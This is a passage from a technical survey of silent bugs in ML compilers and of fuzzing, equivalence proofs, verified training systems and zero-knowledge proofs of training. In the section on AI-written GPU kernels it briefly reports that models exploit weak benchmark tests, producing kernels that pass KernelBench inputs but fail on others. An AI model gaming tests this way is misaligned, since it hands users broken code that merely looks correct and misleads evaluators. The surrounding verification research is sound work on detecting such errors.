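*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a top-k bug in the same compiler but does not link it to Claude. To sort 1,024 numbers in parallel, XLA arranged them in 8 rows of 128. Counting from zero, the number in row *m* and column *l* comes from position 128*m* + *l* in the original list, but the compiled code computed *m* + 8*l*. For row 3 and column 5, it returned position 43 instead of 389. In a language model, this mistake would attach a high score to the wrong token.

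In another case, a customer's evaluation results fell by a factor of 100 after an XLA update. The compiled code computed a sum in parts, but a later part overwrote the earlier one instead of being added to it. Google's automatic tests had flagged the fault a few days earlier, but the fix was not ready.

### Testing compilers with random networks

XLA's developers maintain nearly 200,000 test cases, but silent bugs still get through. People tend to write tests for the problems they expect, so researchers also use fuzzers that generate networks automatically.

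A random combination of operations is usually not a valid network, because the tensor shapes do not fit. *NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) solves this with a fuzzer that adds one operation at a time, leaves the sizes as unknowns, and uses the solver Z3 to find sizes that satisfy the shape rules. Z3 tends to choose 1 where it can, which can hide bugs. One bug in TVM appeared when a network added a 1-by-1-by-48 tensor to the output of a convolution, but not when the tensor was 1 by 1 by 1. NNSmith therefore requires each size to lie in a randomly chosen range.

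The network also needs weights and inputs. With PyTorch's usual starting weights, 56.8% of generated networks with 20 operations produced an infinity or NaN somewhere, which makes a comparison of the outputs meaningless. NNSmith looks for better values by gradient descent. If a network takes the square root of a negative *x*, for instance, the fuzzer minimises

loss = max(−*x*, 0)

by changing the network's weights and inputs until *x* is no longer negative. Where an operation such as ReLU has a slope of 0, it uses a surrogate gradient. The search succeeds for 98% of the networks.

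NNSmith then runs the compiled network and compares its output with PyTorch's. If the outputs differ, it compiles the network again with optimizations off. A difference between the outputs of the two compiled versions points to a faulty optimization. In seven months, NNSmith found 72 new bugs in TVM, PyTorch and two other systems, and developers confirmed 58 of them.

Fuzzers are much less effective against the silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler. Li and colleagues ran NNSmith and four newer tools on versions of PyTorch that contained 77 of the bugs from their study. They counted a bug as found if one of a tool's tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Together the five tools found 26 of the 77 bugs, but none of the 15 graph bugs. NNSmith found four of the 26. Most such tools run each compiled network only once, so they would miss the error in the model with the counter,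 which appears on the fifth call. They also rarely generate the settings and ordinary Python code that graph capture mishandles. The tools generated most of the in-place operations involved in the memory bugs, but seldom applied them to complicated aliases.

AlignGuard starts from past bugs instead. A language model reads each bug's report and fix and writes rules for altering tests, such as "if the test contains a view of a tensor, overwrite part of the view". Another model applies these rules to 341 of PyTorch's own tests. AlignGuard found 23 new silent bugs, 12 of them memory bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23, gave 14 high priority and had fixed 10 when the study appeared.

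Google gets many of its XLA tests from an autotuner it already runs, which tries many ways of dividing up an operation's work to find the fastest. The autotuner now also checks that they all give the same output. AI agents also read the compiler's code, write tests aimed at likely weak points and draft fixes for people to review. The project has led to fixes for over 142 bugs, most of them silent, and another 103 fixes are under review.

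### Which differences are bugs?

Even a correct optimization may change the rounding, so a fuzzer cannot require identical outputs. Liu and colleagues do not count small differences as bugs, but it is difficult to decide how large a difference to allow. A loose limit misses real bugs, while a strict one wastes engineers' time on false alarms. Cano and colleagues say that even a 5% false-alarm rate is enough to make engineers ignore a tool.

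One solution is to compare each difference with normal rounding error, as TTrace and Plumbline do. *Ekka* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing silent errors in software that runs language models, reports the ratio of the difference to the rounding error. For correct components, 99% of the ratios were below 1.5, while the faulty components in nine reproduced bugs had ratios from 3.13 to 1,093.75. The gap is clear, but nine bugs are too few to show that every bug would exceed a limit set within it.

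Extra precision can itself be a bug. Some programs measure how much a number changes when they round it to 16 bits:

*r* = *x* − round₁₆(*x*)

Rounding *x* = 0.1 from 32 bits to 16 and subtracting the result from *x* should give about 0.000024. Cano and colleagues found that XLA skipped the rounding inside a fused kernel, so the program computed *x* − *x* and all 131,072 entries of the result were zero. Splitting the kernel to inspect the values made the bug disappear, because the separate kernels rounded the intermediate result when they stored it in 16 bits.

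Sometimes the compiled answer is the mathematically correct one. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) gives an example in which a program applies softmax, adds up the probabilities and rounds the sum down to a whole number. Probabilities add up to 1, so PyTorch's compiler replaces the sum with 1, and the program returns 1. Without the compiler, floating-point error can make the sum 0.99999994, and the program then returns 0. The paper counts the compiled result as wrong because its standard is the uncompiled program. The compiled result would be right if the standard were real-number arithmetic, so anyone proving a compiler correct must first choose between these standards.

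## Can compiled and distributed networks be proved equivalent to the original?

An equivalence proof shows that a compiled network matches the original on every allowed input, whereas a fuzzer compares them on only a limited number. Researchers have tried proving that a compiler translates every program correctly, proving each of the compiler's rewrite rules correct, and checking each program that an unproved compiler produces. Most of these proofs show equivalence in real-number arithmetic, because optimizations usually change the rounding.

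### Rewrite rules

XLA's algebraic simplifier contains hundreds of rules that replace a group of tensor operations with an equivalent that takes less computation. Most of these rules should work for tensors of any rank (number of dimensions) and any size. XLA's developers rely on unit tests, which check a rule on a few particular tensors.

But a rule can be right at one rank and wrong at the next. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Along each dimension, the left side of the rule keeps the first half of a tensor, rounding up, and the right side keeps every second entry. Both sides then set an entry to zero if all its positions, counted from 0, are at least 1.

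| Tensor | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| List (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2), then (1, 0) | (1, 3), then (1, 0) |
| Matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6), (7, 8, 9) | Rows (1, 2), (4, 5), then (1, 2), (4, 0) | Rows (1, 3), (7, 9), then (1, 3), (7, 0) |

The two sides agree for every list but not for matrices.

Ranks have no upper limit, so nobody can check them all. Arora's team proved that each rule in their language has a sufficient rank: if the rule holds for all ranks up to that one, it holds for all higher ranks too. The example shows why this is plausible. Its two sides can differ only at a position that contains both a 0 and a nonzero number. If the position has no 0, both sides set the entry to zero, and if it has only 0s, both keep the first entry. Suppose they differ at position (0, 1, 1, 2) of a four-dimensional tensor. Dropping the last two dimensions leaves (0, 1), where they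 also differ for a matrix, so checking the rule for matrices would have revealed the error.

TensorRight groups the dimensions that a rule treats alike and computes a rank limit for each group, beyond which it need not check. For every combination of ranks within these limits, it uses the solver Z3 to check whether the two sides of the rule can differ at any position. The dimension sizes are left as unknown whole numbers, so each check covers all sizes.

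The team took 175 rules from XLA's simplifier. It could express 121 of them in TensorRight's language and proved 115, almost all in under a second each. The closest earlier automatic system could express only 18, and checked them only for tensors of fixed rank and size. TensorRight cannot express operations that depend on how a tensor's entries are laid out in memory, such as reshape. The proofs also cover only the rules as the team wrote them in TensorRight's language, so a bug in the C++ code that applies a rule could still produce a wrong network.

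Proofs can also make a compiler faster. One XLA rule merges padding (a border of zeros) into the convolution that follows it, but the developers had restricted it to simple cases. A comment in the code says of the harder ones that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". If the convolution already adds *p* zeros at the edge and spreads its input out by a factor *d*, a border of *q* zeros takes up *dq* places, and the merged padding is

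*p* + *dq*

The existing rule covered only *d* = 1. TensorRight proved a general version, which also handles padding between the entries.

### A verified compiler

Researchers have so far had to design their own language in order to prove a whole compiler for it correct. Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-level Scheduling Rewrites*, did this in the proof assistant Coq for ATL, a small functional language for tensor programs. The programmer optimizes an ATL program by choosing a series of rewrites, and Coq has checked a proof that each rewrite preserves the program's meaning.

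The result is still an ATL program, which a compiler has to turn into loops that read and write memory. In *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (2024), Liu's team proved such a compiler correct. The proof needed a new type system, because the language had relied on safety conditions that nobody had written down. The proof covers every program that passes the type checker, so users don't have to prove anything themselves. The compiled programs ran about as fast as those from Halide, an established compiler for image processing. *A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs* (2026) extends ATL to sparse tensors, which store only their nonzero entries.

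None of this applies to a PyTorch script unless someone rewrites it in ATL. PyTorch's compiler and XLA are much larger than ATL and change constantly, and every change could invalidate part of a proof. Most recent work therefore checks the compiler's output instead of proving the compiler correct.

### Networks split across many GPUs

The natural reference for a model that trains on thousands of GPUs is the same model written for a single GPU. No single GPU could run that version, but a proof doesn't require running it. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares the single-GPU version with the distributed model's execution plan, which lists every operation and data exchange in one training step.

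TrainVerify replaces the numbers in both versions with symbols. Suppose a gradient is the sum of four products and two GPUs compute two products each. After the all-reduce, which adds the GPUs' results, the plan is right if

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃ + *a*₄*b*₄ = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) + (*a*₃*b*₃ + *a*₄*b*₄)

for all values of the symbols. Z3 can prove this. If the plan lacks the all-reduce, the first GPU holds only *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂, and Z3 returns values for which the two sides differ. A second all-reduce, like the one that multiplied some gradients of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 8, would fail the same test.

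The formulas for a whole language model would be far too long, so TrainVerify shortens them in two ways. It first cuts both versions into matching stages and proves each pair equal separately. This is enough, because if *f* = *f*′ and *g* = *g*′ for all inputs, then

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*′(*g*′(*x*))

It then shrinks the tensors, often to two entries per dimension. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula, applied to a different row and column. The positions that the formula reads change at a constant rate from one entry to the next, so two entries determine the pattern, just as two points determine a line. Lu's team proved that if the two versions agree on suitably reduced tensors, they agree on the full ones.

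With these shortcuts, TrainVerify took 8 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, on 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours to verify one for DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 GPUs. Both proofs ran on one server with 32 processor cores. The tool also rejected all 14 faulty plans that the team modelled on real bugs.

It found new errors in nnScaler, the framework that generated the plans. One was in an example that divided a long text among GPUs without dividing the table of word positions to match, so each GPU treated its piece as the beginning of the text.

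Entangle, the tool presented in *It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), checks whether rearranging and adding the split model's outputs can reproduce the original model's outputs. This is a weaker requirement than equality. If reproducing them takes any other computation, the split model has probably left something out.

A bug at ByteDance, where some of the team work, shows how this happens. A layer multiplies its input *X* by weights *A*. The new configuration split *X* into two halves, so each GPU needed all of *A*, but the code still split *A* as well. The full product has four blocks:

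| | *A*₁ | *A*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | *X*₁*A*₁ (first GPU) | *X*₁*A*₂ (missing) |
| *X*₂ | *X*₂*A*₁ (missing) | *X*₂*A*₂ (second GPU) |

No rearrangement can recover the two missing blocks. The bug left the sizes of the intermediate tensors unchanged, so a shape checker would have missed it.

Entangle works through the original model one operation at a time, using algebraic rules such as the one for multiplying a matrix in parts. It therefore stops at the operation where the two versions diverge, which helps locate the bug. Wang and colleagues tried it on nine real bugs, including one found with Entangle. The tool can raise false alarms, for instance if the split model uses a fused kernel and the original does not, but the team encountered none.

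The tests were much smaller than TrainVerify's, with models of up to eight layers split up to eight ways, and each took less than five minutes. Except for ByteDance's own models, the large tests covered only the forward pass, because PyTorch's graph-capture tool does not connect the forward and backward passes. Many bugs in distributed training concern gradients, so this is a serious gap in the evidence. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar tool, Scalify, that checks Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights within minutes. Scalify found five unknown bugs in Amazon's frameworks.

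Serving software often contains a separate implementation of a model, with different operations and its own kernels. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares such versions and generates the algebraic rules it needs to do so. The tool found eight previously unknown problems that developers confirmed. But it tests some rules on random inputs instead of proving them, so a result that two versions are equivalent is not always a proof.

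### GPU kernels

TrainVerify and Entangle assume that the kernel for a matrix product multiplies matrices correctly. Checking this is harder, because a kernel may run thousands of threads at once and its result may depend on their relative timing.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) present Volta in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* and describe it as the first equivalence checker for such programs. Volta runs a kernel on symbols, one thread after another, and records which memory each thread reads and writes. If two threads access the same place without waiting for each other and at least one of them writes, Volta reports a data race. The team proved in the proof assistant Agda that the order of the threads makes no difference if there is no race. A single symbolic run therefore covers every order.

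One of their examples is softmax on four numbers. The simple kernel computes

*e*^*x*₀ / (*e*^*x*₀ + *e*^*x*₁ + *e*^*x*₂ + *e*^*x*₃)

for the first output. A faster kernel reads the numbers once, keeps the largest so far, *M*, and subtracts it from every exponent to avoid overflow. Whenever *M* rises to a new value *M*′, the kernel rescales its running sum:

*e*^(*x*₀ − *M*) × *e*^(*M* − *M*′) = *e*^(*x*₀ − *M*′)

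At the end, the top and bottom of the fraction both contain the factor *e*^(−*M*), which cancels. Volta proves that the two kernels are equal in real arithmetic. Volta took under three minutes on every kernel the team tried, including matrix products and attention. The proof holds only for the sizes in that run, so a kernel for eight numbers needs a separate proof.

### Kernels written by AI

Language models now write many GPU kernels, which are usually tested on random inputs. In KernelBench, a popular benchmark, a model must write a faster kernel for a PyTorch program, and the kernel's outputs are compared with the program's. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) reports that a later study, *KernelBench-Verified*, showed that models can exploit weaknesses in such tests. The resulting kernels look correct and fast on the benchmark's inputs but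 fail on others.

In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's tests and found that at least 600 were wrong. One should have added up 64 numbers, but its loop stopped a step early and it added only 32. The next operation, GELU, turns large negative numbers into almost zero. On the benchmark's random inputs, the correct and incorrect sums were both so negative that the final outputs differed by at most 0.0005, within the allowed 0.01.

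The team's tool, Dirigo, picks one entry of the output and uses Z3 to check whether any input makes the two programs differ there. A wrong kernel is usually wrong at many entries, so checking a few tends to find the bug. Checking every entry amounts to a proof of equivalence in real arithmetic, and 1,646 kernels passed this stricter check. The remaining 4,742 are undecided.

Other teams also have AI agents write the proofs. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check that a kernel computes the same function as a PyTorch program. Its main example is an AI-written kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies matrices in 16 rounds. In each round, 32 threads copy a slice of both matrices into shared memory and then multiply the slices. The kernel lacks a barrier that it needs between rounds to make every thread wait until all of them have finished reading.

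A single memory cell is enough to show the problem. It should hold 3 in the first round and 5 in the second, and a slow thread adds up what it reads:

| Event | With the barrier | Without it, in an unlucky order |
|---|---|---|
| First round: a fast thread stores 3 | Cell holds 3 | Cell holds 3 |
| The fast thread moves on | It waits | It stores 5 |
| The slow thread reads for the first round | 3 | 5 |
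| The slow thread reads for the second round | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |

The faulty kernel can pass every test, because on a particular GPU the reads may always happen to finish in time. Nvidia does not guarantee that order, so a new GPU could expose the bug. LARK instead requires a proof that between barriers, no thread *t* writes to a location that another thread *u* reads or writes:

writes(*t*) ∩ (reads(*u*) ∪ writes(*u*)) = ∅

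For the kernel without the barrier, this proof fails and the tool names two threads that meet at the same cell.

Once a kernel passes, LARK can treat its threads as if they ran one after another. An agent divides the kernel into segments, proves that the division changes nothing, and proves that the segments together compute the PyTorch function. Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the agent leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem.

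The model GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 kernels for single operations, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels that combine several, including a version of attention. The two failures occurred because the agents ran out of attempts or budget, so they do not suggest bugs. The proofs use many tokens, with Opus 5.5 reading an average of 107 million per kernel. The team also made 42 deliberately broken versions of proved kernels, and LARK rejected them all.

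The team then tried ten kernels from widely used open-source projects and proved nine. The tenth, a softmax kernel from the project llm.c, has a data race, meaning that a thread reads a cell that another thread may be writing. The reading thread discards the value, so the output is right and no test could detect the race. LARK rejects such kernels because its rule forbids every overlap, harmful or not. To fit the kernels into LARK, the team altered most of them slightly, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, and the theorems apply to the altered versions.

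### A ReLU that returns −0

Browne and colleagues prove equivalence in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. This format has two zeros, +0 and −0. They compare as equal, but 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞.

In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to write a kernel that multiplies matrices, adds a bias and applies ReLU. It used the textbook definition of ReLU, "if *y* < 0, return 0, otherwise return *y*". This returns −0 when *y* is −0, but the reference returns +0 for both +0 and −0.

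| *y* | Reference | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | +0 | +0 |
| +0 | +0 | +0 |
| −0 | +0 | −0 |

The comparison −0 < 0 is false, so the kernel returns −0 unchanged. The kernel would have passed a proof over the real numbers, which have only one zero. Opus 5 made the same mistake in three rounds before it found the cause. It then tried "if *y* ≤ 0", which gives the right answer everywhere, but the automatic prover could not prove this, and a later version passed.

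This difference would rarely affect a network's answers, but another could hide a failure. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote a softmax kernel using a library function that ignores NaN when finding the largest number. The reference passes NaN on, which at least warns the user that something has gone wrong. The checker rejected that kernel in all five attempts.

The system checks thread safety separately, with a verifier called VerCors. Each model attempted 30 KernelBench problems:

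| | Equivalence proved | Thread safety proved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The equivalence proofs treat the kernel as a sequential program, which is valid only if its threads don't interfere. The result is therefore incomplete for the eight Opus 5 kernels that don't have both proofs. Some of the safety failures may reflect gaps in the proof rather than unsafe kernels. One kernel was safe from the start, but VerCors couldn't confirm this until Opus 5 stated the sizes of the kernel's arrays.

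### What the proofs take for granted

| Tool | Arithmetic | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Exact | The kernels, the communication libraries and the symbolic version of each operation |
| Entangle | Exact | The algebraic rules, the captured graphs and the user's description of how the inputs correspond |
| Volta | Exact | Its model of Nvidia's instructions and the reference kernel |
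| LARK | Exact | Its Lean model of the GPU and an AI-written Lean version of the PyTorch program |
| Browne and colleagues' system | 32-bit | The translation of the kernel into Lean, the automatic solver and VerCors |

LARK's developers tested each instruction in their model against a real GPU on random inputs, which is good evidence but not a proof. Their model also assumes the GPU has unlimited memory, so a proved kernel could still write outside the memory a program has reserved for it.

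A proof that two programs are equivalent in exact arithmetic doesn't show how much their results will differ in practice. *AutoParallel* (2026) describes two runs that trained the same 8-billion-weight model from the same start on the same data, but divided the work differently. Over the last 100 of 1,000 steps, their losses differed by 0.80% on average. Changing only the layout in one of the two training programs produced almost the same difference, 0.82%, so the gap is probably due to rounding.

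Proofs about rounded numbers avoid this uncertainty but rule out many optimizations. Browne and colleagues' specification fixes the order of each sum, which fast kernels usually change, though their kernels did not need to be fast. The specification can't match PyTorch bit for bit in every case, since PyTorch's matrix kernels may add in another order. The proofs also leave functions such as the exponential undefined and assume that the kernel and PyTorch compute them identically. This assumption is reasonable on one GPU but can fail between a GPU and a CPU.

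All of these tools treat the original program as correct. If a script applies softmax twice, a correct compiler will preserve the mistake, and a proof of equivalence will succeed.

### Any weights at all

To a compiler or a kernel, the weights are one more input. The statement to prove is

compiled(*x*, *w*) = original(*x*, *w*)  for all pictures *x* and all weights *w*

This generality is useful because training changes the weights at every step. The digit classifier goes through 9,375 updates, and a single proof covers the network after each of them. The same proof still applies when the network is retrained on new data.

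For the same reason, the proof cannot depend on how good the weights are. It holds for a classifier that is trained, untrained or trained on wrong labels. If the original misclassifies 218 of the 10,000 test pictures, in exact arithmetic the compiled version misclassifies the same 218 and gives the same wrong digit for each.

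## What does a verified training system prove?

Equivalence proofs assume the original program is correct. Checking that program requires comparing it with the mathematics it is meant to implement. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) did this in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* for Certigrad, a training system they built in the proof assistant Lean. They wrote the program, its specification and the proof in the same language, and describe their work as the first use of machine-checked proof to develop a machine-learning system.

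### A proof that gets stuck

Their introductory example is softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU:

softplus(*x*) = ln(1 + *e*ˣ)

Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + *e*ˣ), which is wrong. The specification requires the program's result to equal the derivative of softplus for every *x*. The programmer tells Lean to expand the definitions and apply the known derivative rules, and Lean then displays what remains to be proved:

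```
1 / (1 + exp x) = exp x / (1 + exp x)
```

At *x* = 1 the left side is 0.269 and the right side is 0.731, so no proof exists. The right side is the correct derivative, and once the programmer copies it into the program, the same commands complete the proof. A test at *x* = 0 would have missed the error, because both sides equal 1/2 there.

### The main theorem

Certigrad trains networks that contain random steps, such as the variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a few numbers, adds random noise to them and tries to reconstruct the picture. The loss for one picture therefore varies from run to run, even with the same weights. Training should reduce the expected loss, the average over all possible noise, but the program computes the gradient for one random draw of the noise.

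Such a gradient should be correct on average, as an example with one weight shows. Let *z* = *θ* + *ε*, where *ε* is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the loss be *z*². The expected loss is *θ*² + 1, so its gradient is 2*θ*, which is 6 at *θ* = 3. The gradient for a single draw is 2(*θ* + *ε*), which at *θ* = 3 is 7 if *ε* is 0.5 and 4 if *ε* is −1. Its average over all draws is 6, the same as the gradient of the expected loss, so statisticians call it an unbiased estimate.

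Selsam and colleagues proved that Certigrad's gradients are unbiased for every network *g* that users can build from its operations, and for all weights *θ*, provided that some preconditions hold:

E[bprop(*g*, *θ*, *X*)] = ∇E[cost(*g*, *X*)]

Here *X* stands for all the values the network computes in one random run, bprop is the program that computes the gradient, and cost adds up the losses. E is the average over the random draws, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to *θ*.

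| Precondition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| WellFormed | Each node of the network has its own identifier, and each loss is a single number |
| GradsExist | The operations that need a derivative have one, whatever the random draws |
| IntegralsExist | The averages in the theorem exist |
| CanDiffUnderInts | The conditions hold for exchanging the order of averaging and differentiating |

Exchanging the gradient and the expectation is not always valid. Suppose the loss is 1 when *θ* + *ε* is positive and 0 otherwise, and *ε* follows the standard normal distribution. The expected loss is the probability that *θ* + *ε* is positive, and its derivative at *θ* = 0 is about 0.4. But a tiny change in *θ* almost never changes the loss for a single draw of *ε*, so the sampled gradient is 0, and so is its average. GradsExist excludes this network because the loss jumps when *θ* + *ε* is 0.

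### What the proof exposed

The team began with a placeholder that always returned zero. The places where the proof got stuck showed them what the program needed to return. The first complete version handled one weight at a time and did not store intermediate results. After proving it correct, the team wrote a faster version that stores and reuses results, and proved the two equivalent. The faster version was short and simple, but the proof exposed one conceptual error and one syntactic error in it.

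The specification also had errors. The team did not discover that the equation is false without the conditions WellFormed and GradsExist until they tried to prove it.

The proof also depends on axioms. The team did not construct real numbers and integrals from scratch, but assumed their standard properties. A single false axiom can make such a proof worthless. For instance, the rule *x*/*x* = 1, without the condition that *x* is not 0, gives

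0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

and from 0 = 1 anything follows. To save work, the team's first axioms deliberately left out conditions about whether integrals exist. Correcting them added the last two preconditions to the theorem but required no change to the program. In hindsight, the team had removed all the bugs well before the proof was complete. It suggests that other developers could get much of the benefit from a partial proof, though the evidence is one system built by experts in the method.

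### Training with Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues also proved two optimizations correct. One replaces part of a random estimate with an exact formula, and the other rewrites the network so that its random draws no longer depend on the weights. People usually derive such formulas by hand, and a sign error may show up only as disappointing results.

The team then proved that a particular variational autoencoder meets all the preconditions, and trained it on MNIST with Adam. Its loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, but each pass through the data took 7% longer on two processor cores. The proof doesn't slow training, because Lean checks it once, during development.

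Several parts of this run lie outside the proof. The theorem uses real numbers, but the program ran in floating point. For speed, the program passed its tensor operations to Eigen, a C++ library, so the theorem applies only if Eigen computes the same functions as the proof's operations. The random-number generator must also produce the distributions that the theorem assumes. The theorems cover the network's gradients and optimizations but not Adam, so a bug in Adam's update rule could have gone undetected.

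### TorchLean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a much broader system for the current version of Lean. Programmers define a network with commands similar to PyTorch's, and TorchLean converts it into a graph of operations. It uses the same graph to run the network, differentiate it and prove things about it, so no export step can change the network between these tasks.

The theorem about reverse-mode differentiation covers every supported graph whose operations all have derivative rules that have been proved correct. For a network with one loss, the backward pass returns the exact gradient in real arithmetic. The theorem needs an extra condition for ReLU at 0.

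| | Certigrad | TorchLean |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient theorem | Average gradient of networks with random steps | Exact gradient of supported graphs without random steps |
| Rounding | Outside the proofs | Separate theorems about 32-bit arithmetic |
| Fast arithmetic | Eigen, unproved | GPU kernels, unproved |
| Particular weights | No theorems | Checked certificates |

TorchLean has two models of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. One computes each result exactly and then rounds it, which makes it possible to bound the error of a whole network. The other reproduces the format bit by bit, including −0 and NaN. A proof shows that the two agree on basic arithmetic as long as no result overflows or becomes NaN, but it doesn't show that a real processor matches the bit-level model. Running that model is also very slow. In one experiment with a network that controls a machine, a stage that took PyTorch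 about 0.015 seconds took TorchLean about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long.

Programmers who need speed can use GPU kernels instead. TorchLean specifies what each kernel should compute and explicitly assumes that the kernel matches this specification, which developers can test. Like Eigen, the kernels are not proved correct, but readers of a TorchLean result can see which assumptions it depends on.

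TorchLean can also prove statements about one particular setting of the weights. An outside program, which nobody has to trust, searches for bounds on the network's outputs and writes them down as a certificate *C*. A checker in Lean then tests whether the certificate establishes the desired property Φ of the network *G*:

checkCert(*G*, Φ, *C*) = true  ⟹  Φ holds for *G*

George and colleagues tried this on a single-layer classifier for 8-by-8-pixel digits. It classified 349 of 360 test pictures correctly, and for 318 of them the checker confirmed that changing every input value by up to 0.02 could not change the answer. Larger networks are harder to verify. On 30 problems about MNIST networks, the methods that Lean checked proved at most 6, while an outside solver reported proving 13, which Lean had not checked.

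### Where did these weights come from?

Certigrad's theorem covers all weights, so it cannot show that a particular file of weights came from Certigrad. A company could publish a verified training program and a dataset, then release a model trained some other way. A zero-knowledge proof of training is meant to rule this out. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a proof that someone trained a model correctly on a certain dataset, without revealing the model or the data. The trainer first publishes a commitment to each, a short fingerprint that makes it practically impossible to substitute a different one later.

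The proof has to account for every number in the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Most of these numbers come from matrix products, whose entries are long sums. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the method that many of these systems use to check them, called sumcheck. Suppose a trainer has committed to the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The polynomial

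*f*(*a*, *b*) = 2 + 3*a* + *b* + *ab*

equals these four numbers when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. The check then takes two rounds:

| Round | The trainer sends | The checker confirms | The checker picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *f*(*a*, 0) + *f*(*a*, 1) = 5 + 7*a* | Values at 0 and 1: 5 + 12 = 17 | *a* = 10, which gives 75 |
| 2 | *f*(10, *b*) = 32 + 11*b* | Values at 0 and 1: 32 + 43 = 75 | *b* = 4, which gives 76 |

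Finally, the trainer uses the commitment to prove that *f*(10, 4) is 76. A trainer who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a different line in the first round. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so with a random *a* the trainer would almost certainly have to prove a false value in the next round, and the check against the commitment would fail at the end. A sum of a million terms needs only 20 rounds. Real systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime and hide the values that this example reveals. For functions such as softmax, they prove that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

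Such a proof takes much longer to produce than to check. Kaizen, the system Abbaszadeh and colleagues built, took 22 minutes per update to produce a proof for an image network with 10 million weights. The proof covers the whole run up to that update, and checking it takes about a tenth of a second however long the run was. At 22 minutes per update, proving the 9,375 updates in the digit classifier's training would take 143 days. An earlier system, *zkDL* (2023), needs less than a second per update for a network of similar size.

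In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that steps of language-model training were carried out correctly, for a kind of training that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

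These proofs also need exact arithmetic, so the model has to use fixed-point numbers instead of floating point, which makes the computation slightly different from the one GPUs normally run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, consider this unacceptable for training, where the aim is to prove what the GPUs actually did. They propose a design that would check the floating-point results of randomly chosen steps and slow the largest training runs by an estimated 2 to 10%. Nobody has built it yet, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years.

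A trainer can manipulate a model even when the training program runs correctly. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the trainer usually chooses the random seed. A dishonest trainer could try many seeds, keep a model with a hidden bias and give a valid proof that the program produced it. Their method instead proves that the weights are close to the best possible ones. It works only when training is a convex problem, as it is for some simple models but not for the digit classifier, which has a hidden layer.

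Some work under the same name proves nothing about how the model was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer first commits to the finished weights. An auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them, which measures how well the model predicts those texts. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

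### Replaying one update in a hundred

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept a weaker guarantee in return for much lower overhead. Their software runs alongside training. Before each update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data, and after the update it records fingerprints of the new weights and state. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can change an old record without breaking the chain.

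Once a record is fixed, a pseudorandom number computed from it determines whether the software repeats that update and compares the results. The trainer therefore can't know in advance which updates will be checked. With checks on 1% of updates, the chance that *k* false updates all escape is about

0.99ᵏ

A single false update escapes detection 99% of the time, but the chance that 500 all escape is below 1%. Liu and Sharma argue that the system can therefore detect attacks large enough to matter, and in their experiments it did so almost every time.

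Fingerprinting the weights has to be fast because it happens at every update. The software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the product. A change that leaves the product the same has to alter many weights, so comparing a few individual weights is likely to reveal it.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they split between two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system performs best when training is split between GPUs, because it can copy data while they communicate. The resulting record can also show whether a particular text was in the training data.

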